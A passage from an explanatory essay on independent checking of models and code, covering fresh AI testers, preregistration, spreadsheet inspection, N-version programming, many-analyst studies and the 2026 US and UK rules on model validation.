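| A fresh agent that wrote tests from the specification, then added more after seeing the code | 95.4% |

Here a fresh start seems to have mattered more than not seeing the code, perhaps because the code was correct. Builders don't know in advance whether their code is correct, so the last procedure in the table is the safest. It also raised the most false alarms. Even after Sion and April allowed for a defect in their own test software, the procedure would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 trials. Most of the tests that were actually wrong required behaviour that the specification had left open.

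### Preregistration

Scientists fix their tests in advance by preregistering them, which means recording a hypothesis and an analysis plan before seeing the data. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

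Reduced researcher bias may explain only part of this large gap. Suppose researchers who write ordinary articles are completely honest and 44% of their hypotheses also succeed. If journals published every success and one in 30 failures, 96% of the published results would be successes. Registered Reports prevent both this kind of selection and biased analysis, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, but even among the others, only about half of the hypotheses succeeded.

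Selective publication does harm even if nobody misreads a result. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2020) gives an example in which experiments produce a positive result 80% of the time when an effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the effect, and a negative one has a ratio of about 0.21. If the odds start even, three positive and three negative results bring them to about 38 to 1 in favour of the effect. If four more negative results went unpublished, the odds given all ten results are about 13 to 1 against it.

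In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported a similar pattern in large, US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Changes in medicine may also explain some of the drop, because a new treatment has less room to help patients who already receive a good one.

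Preregistration would help the inventor who could compare her method with an equally good rival in eight ways, because naming one comparison in advance would cut her chance of a win to 50%. But she can still name a comparison that suits her method, because preregistration records the test without making it severe.

A plan may also work badly when the data contain something unexpected. Blinded analysts can adapt to such surprises by looking at disguised data, though they need a second person to prepare it, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*. Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2023) compared blinding with preregistration by having 120 teams analyse the same data on religion and well-being. About half of the teams preregistered their analysis, and the rest planned it on disguised data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and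 the two methods took about the same time. This is rare experimental evidence about blinding, although keeping to a plan doesn't necessarily make the conclusion less biased.

### More people checking the same model

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. They then inspected it again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. But no group found an error that all three members had missed when working alone, and one group left out an error that a member had already found. A manager could therefore combine the three members' lists instead of holding a meeting.

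If all the errors had been equally easy to find and the students' searches had been independent, three students would together have found 95% (1 − 0.37³). They found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone. Teams also fell short in a software experiment that Panko cites elsewhere. People working alone found 23% of the faults in a program and teams of three found 44%, compared with the 54% expected from independent searches. Extra inspectors are most useful for difficult errors, but those are also the errors that all the inspectors are most likely to miss.

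Hiring a more experienced inspector may not solve this. Panko describes a 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues in which accountants found slightly more errors than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones.

None of Panko's students had built the spreadsheet, so his experiment shows the value of more inspectors but not whether an outsider does better than the builder. The students were also overconfident about their inspections. An outsider has no attachment to the model but can still stop checking too early. Buchka's survey did compare inventors with outsiders, but the gap it found has other possible explanations.

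### Building the model twice

A second person can also rebuild the whole model. Grossman describes how Colver's company, Operis, makes its own version of a client's spreadsheet and compares the outputs. The second version supplies the expected results, so nobody has to judge whether the answer looks right. The method works only to the extent that the two builders make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The programs were reliable, failing on about 700 inputs each on average, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Sion and April cite the experiment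 as evidence that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

This matters most to an engineer who wants several programs to vote on the right answer and multiplies their failure rates to calculate how safe the system is. The same results are more encouraging for a tester. Two versions picked at random failed together on only about 13 inputs in a million, so comparing their outputs would have exposed about 98% of either one's failures.

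A builder shouldn't expect to catch 98% of all mistakes, though, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure only when a program departed from the intended behaviour, and everyone worked from the same specification. If the builder of the investment appraisal describes the project to a colleague and forgets maintenance, both will get 991, so the colleague needs to work from the contracts rather than the builder's summary.

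Using a different AI model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. When Sion and April used another company's model as the tester, it detected 85.1% of the planted faults, the same share as the builder's own tests and a smaller share than a fresh copy of the builder's model. They compared only one pair of models, so the other company's model may just have been a weaker tester.

When there is no known right answer to compare with, separate analyses can at least show how much the result depends on the analyst. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) asked 29 teams to use the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant link. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect, and the median was 1.3 times the risk for dark-skinned players. The teams reviewed one another's methods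 before seeing the results, which kept them from favouring methods that gave an answer they liked. Few organisations could afford 29 teams for one question, but comparing the estimates of even two would have shown a reader not to trust a single estimate too much.

### What official rules require in 2026

US banking agencies replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they withdrew, including the 2011 guidance, which said that people who had built a model, or had a stake in its approval, should generally not validate it.

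The new guidance still calls for independent challenge and warns of conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. But it says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its staff. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, as long as the bank gives more attention to the model's limits.

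The guidance doesn't cover generative AI. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would count even though it ran on spreadsheets, because it applied statistical theory.

The UK government is stricter about who does the checking. Its current AQuA Book requires a separate assurer to check the analyst's work. The rule is worded with "shall", which the Government Analysis Function uses only for requirements that apply in all circumstances. How independent the assurer must be depends on the complexity of the work and the harm an error could do. A colleague may be enough for a simple calculation, while a large and risky model may need an external audit. If there isn't time for adequate checks, the analysts should say so in a statement of the model's known limits.

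Under the US approach, a bank could decide that a rigorous review by someone close to the model's builder is independent enough, while a UK department could appoint a separate assurer who has too little time or knowledge to find errors. The AQuA Book describes how the Department for Education's checks failed to catch an error in school funding for 2024–25. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk model had also passed a separate review.

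### What someone working alone can do

The best direct evidence is for extra inspectors and fresh testers, because researchers planted errors and counted how many each person or AI agent found. Results differ greatly between studies with and without preregistration, but there are several possible explanations for the differences. Physicists have good reasons for blinding their results, but nobody has measured how much bias it removes. Pryor's tests are based on logic and her own experience, which is enough to justify a check that takes two minutes.

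Each procedure also leaves room for some bias, and most have a version that needs little or no help.

| Procedure | Bias that can still operate | Version for a lone builder |
|---|---|---|
| Blind analysis | Choosing easy checks, or explaining the result away after seeing it | Have a program add a secret random number, and remove it only after finishing a written list of checks |
| Tests fixed in advance | Choosing tests the model will pass | Write down inputs and correct answers before building |
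| Preregistration | Optimism about the hypothesis, and a plan that can't prove it wrong | Send a colleague a dated note of the data, method and measure of success |
| Inspection | Overconfidence about how much the inspector has found | Read every formula against the original documents, not from memory |
| Rebuilding | Any false belief the two builders share | Calculate the main result again by a different method |

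Rebuilding is the hardest of these to do alone, because the same person brings the same beliefs to both versions. Getting a second version from an AI model now takes little effort. The builder of the investment appraisal could open a new conversation, give the model the contracts and last year's accounts, and ask it to value the project without showing it his spreadsheet or list of costs.
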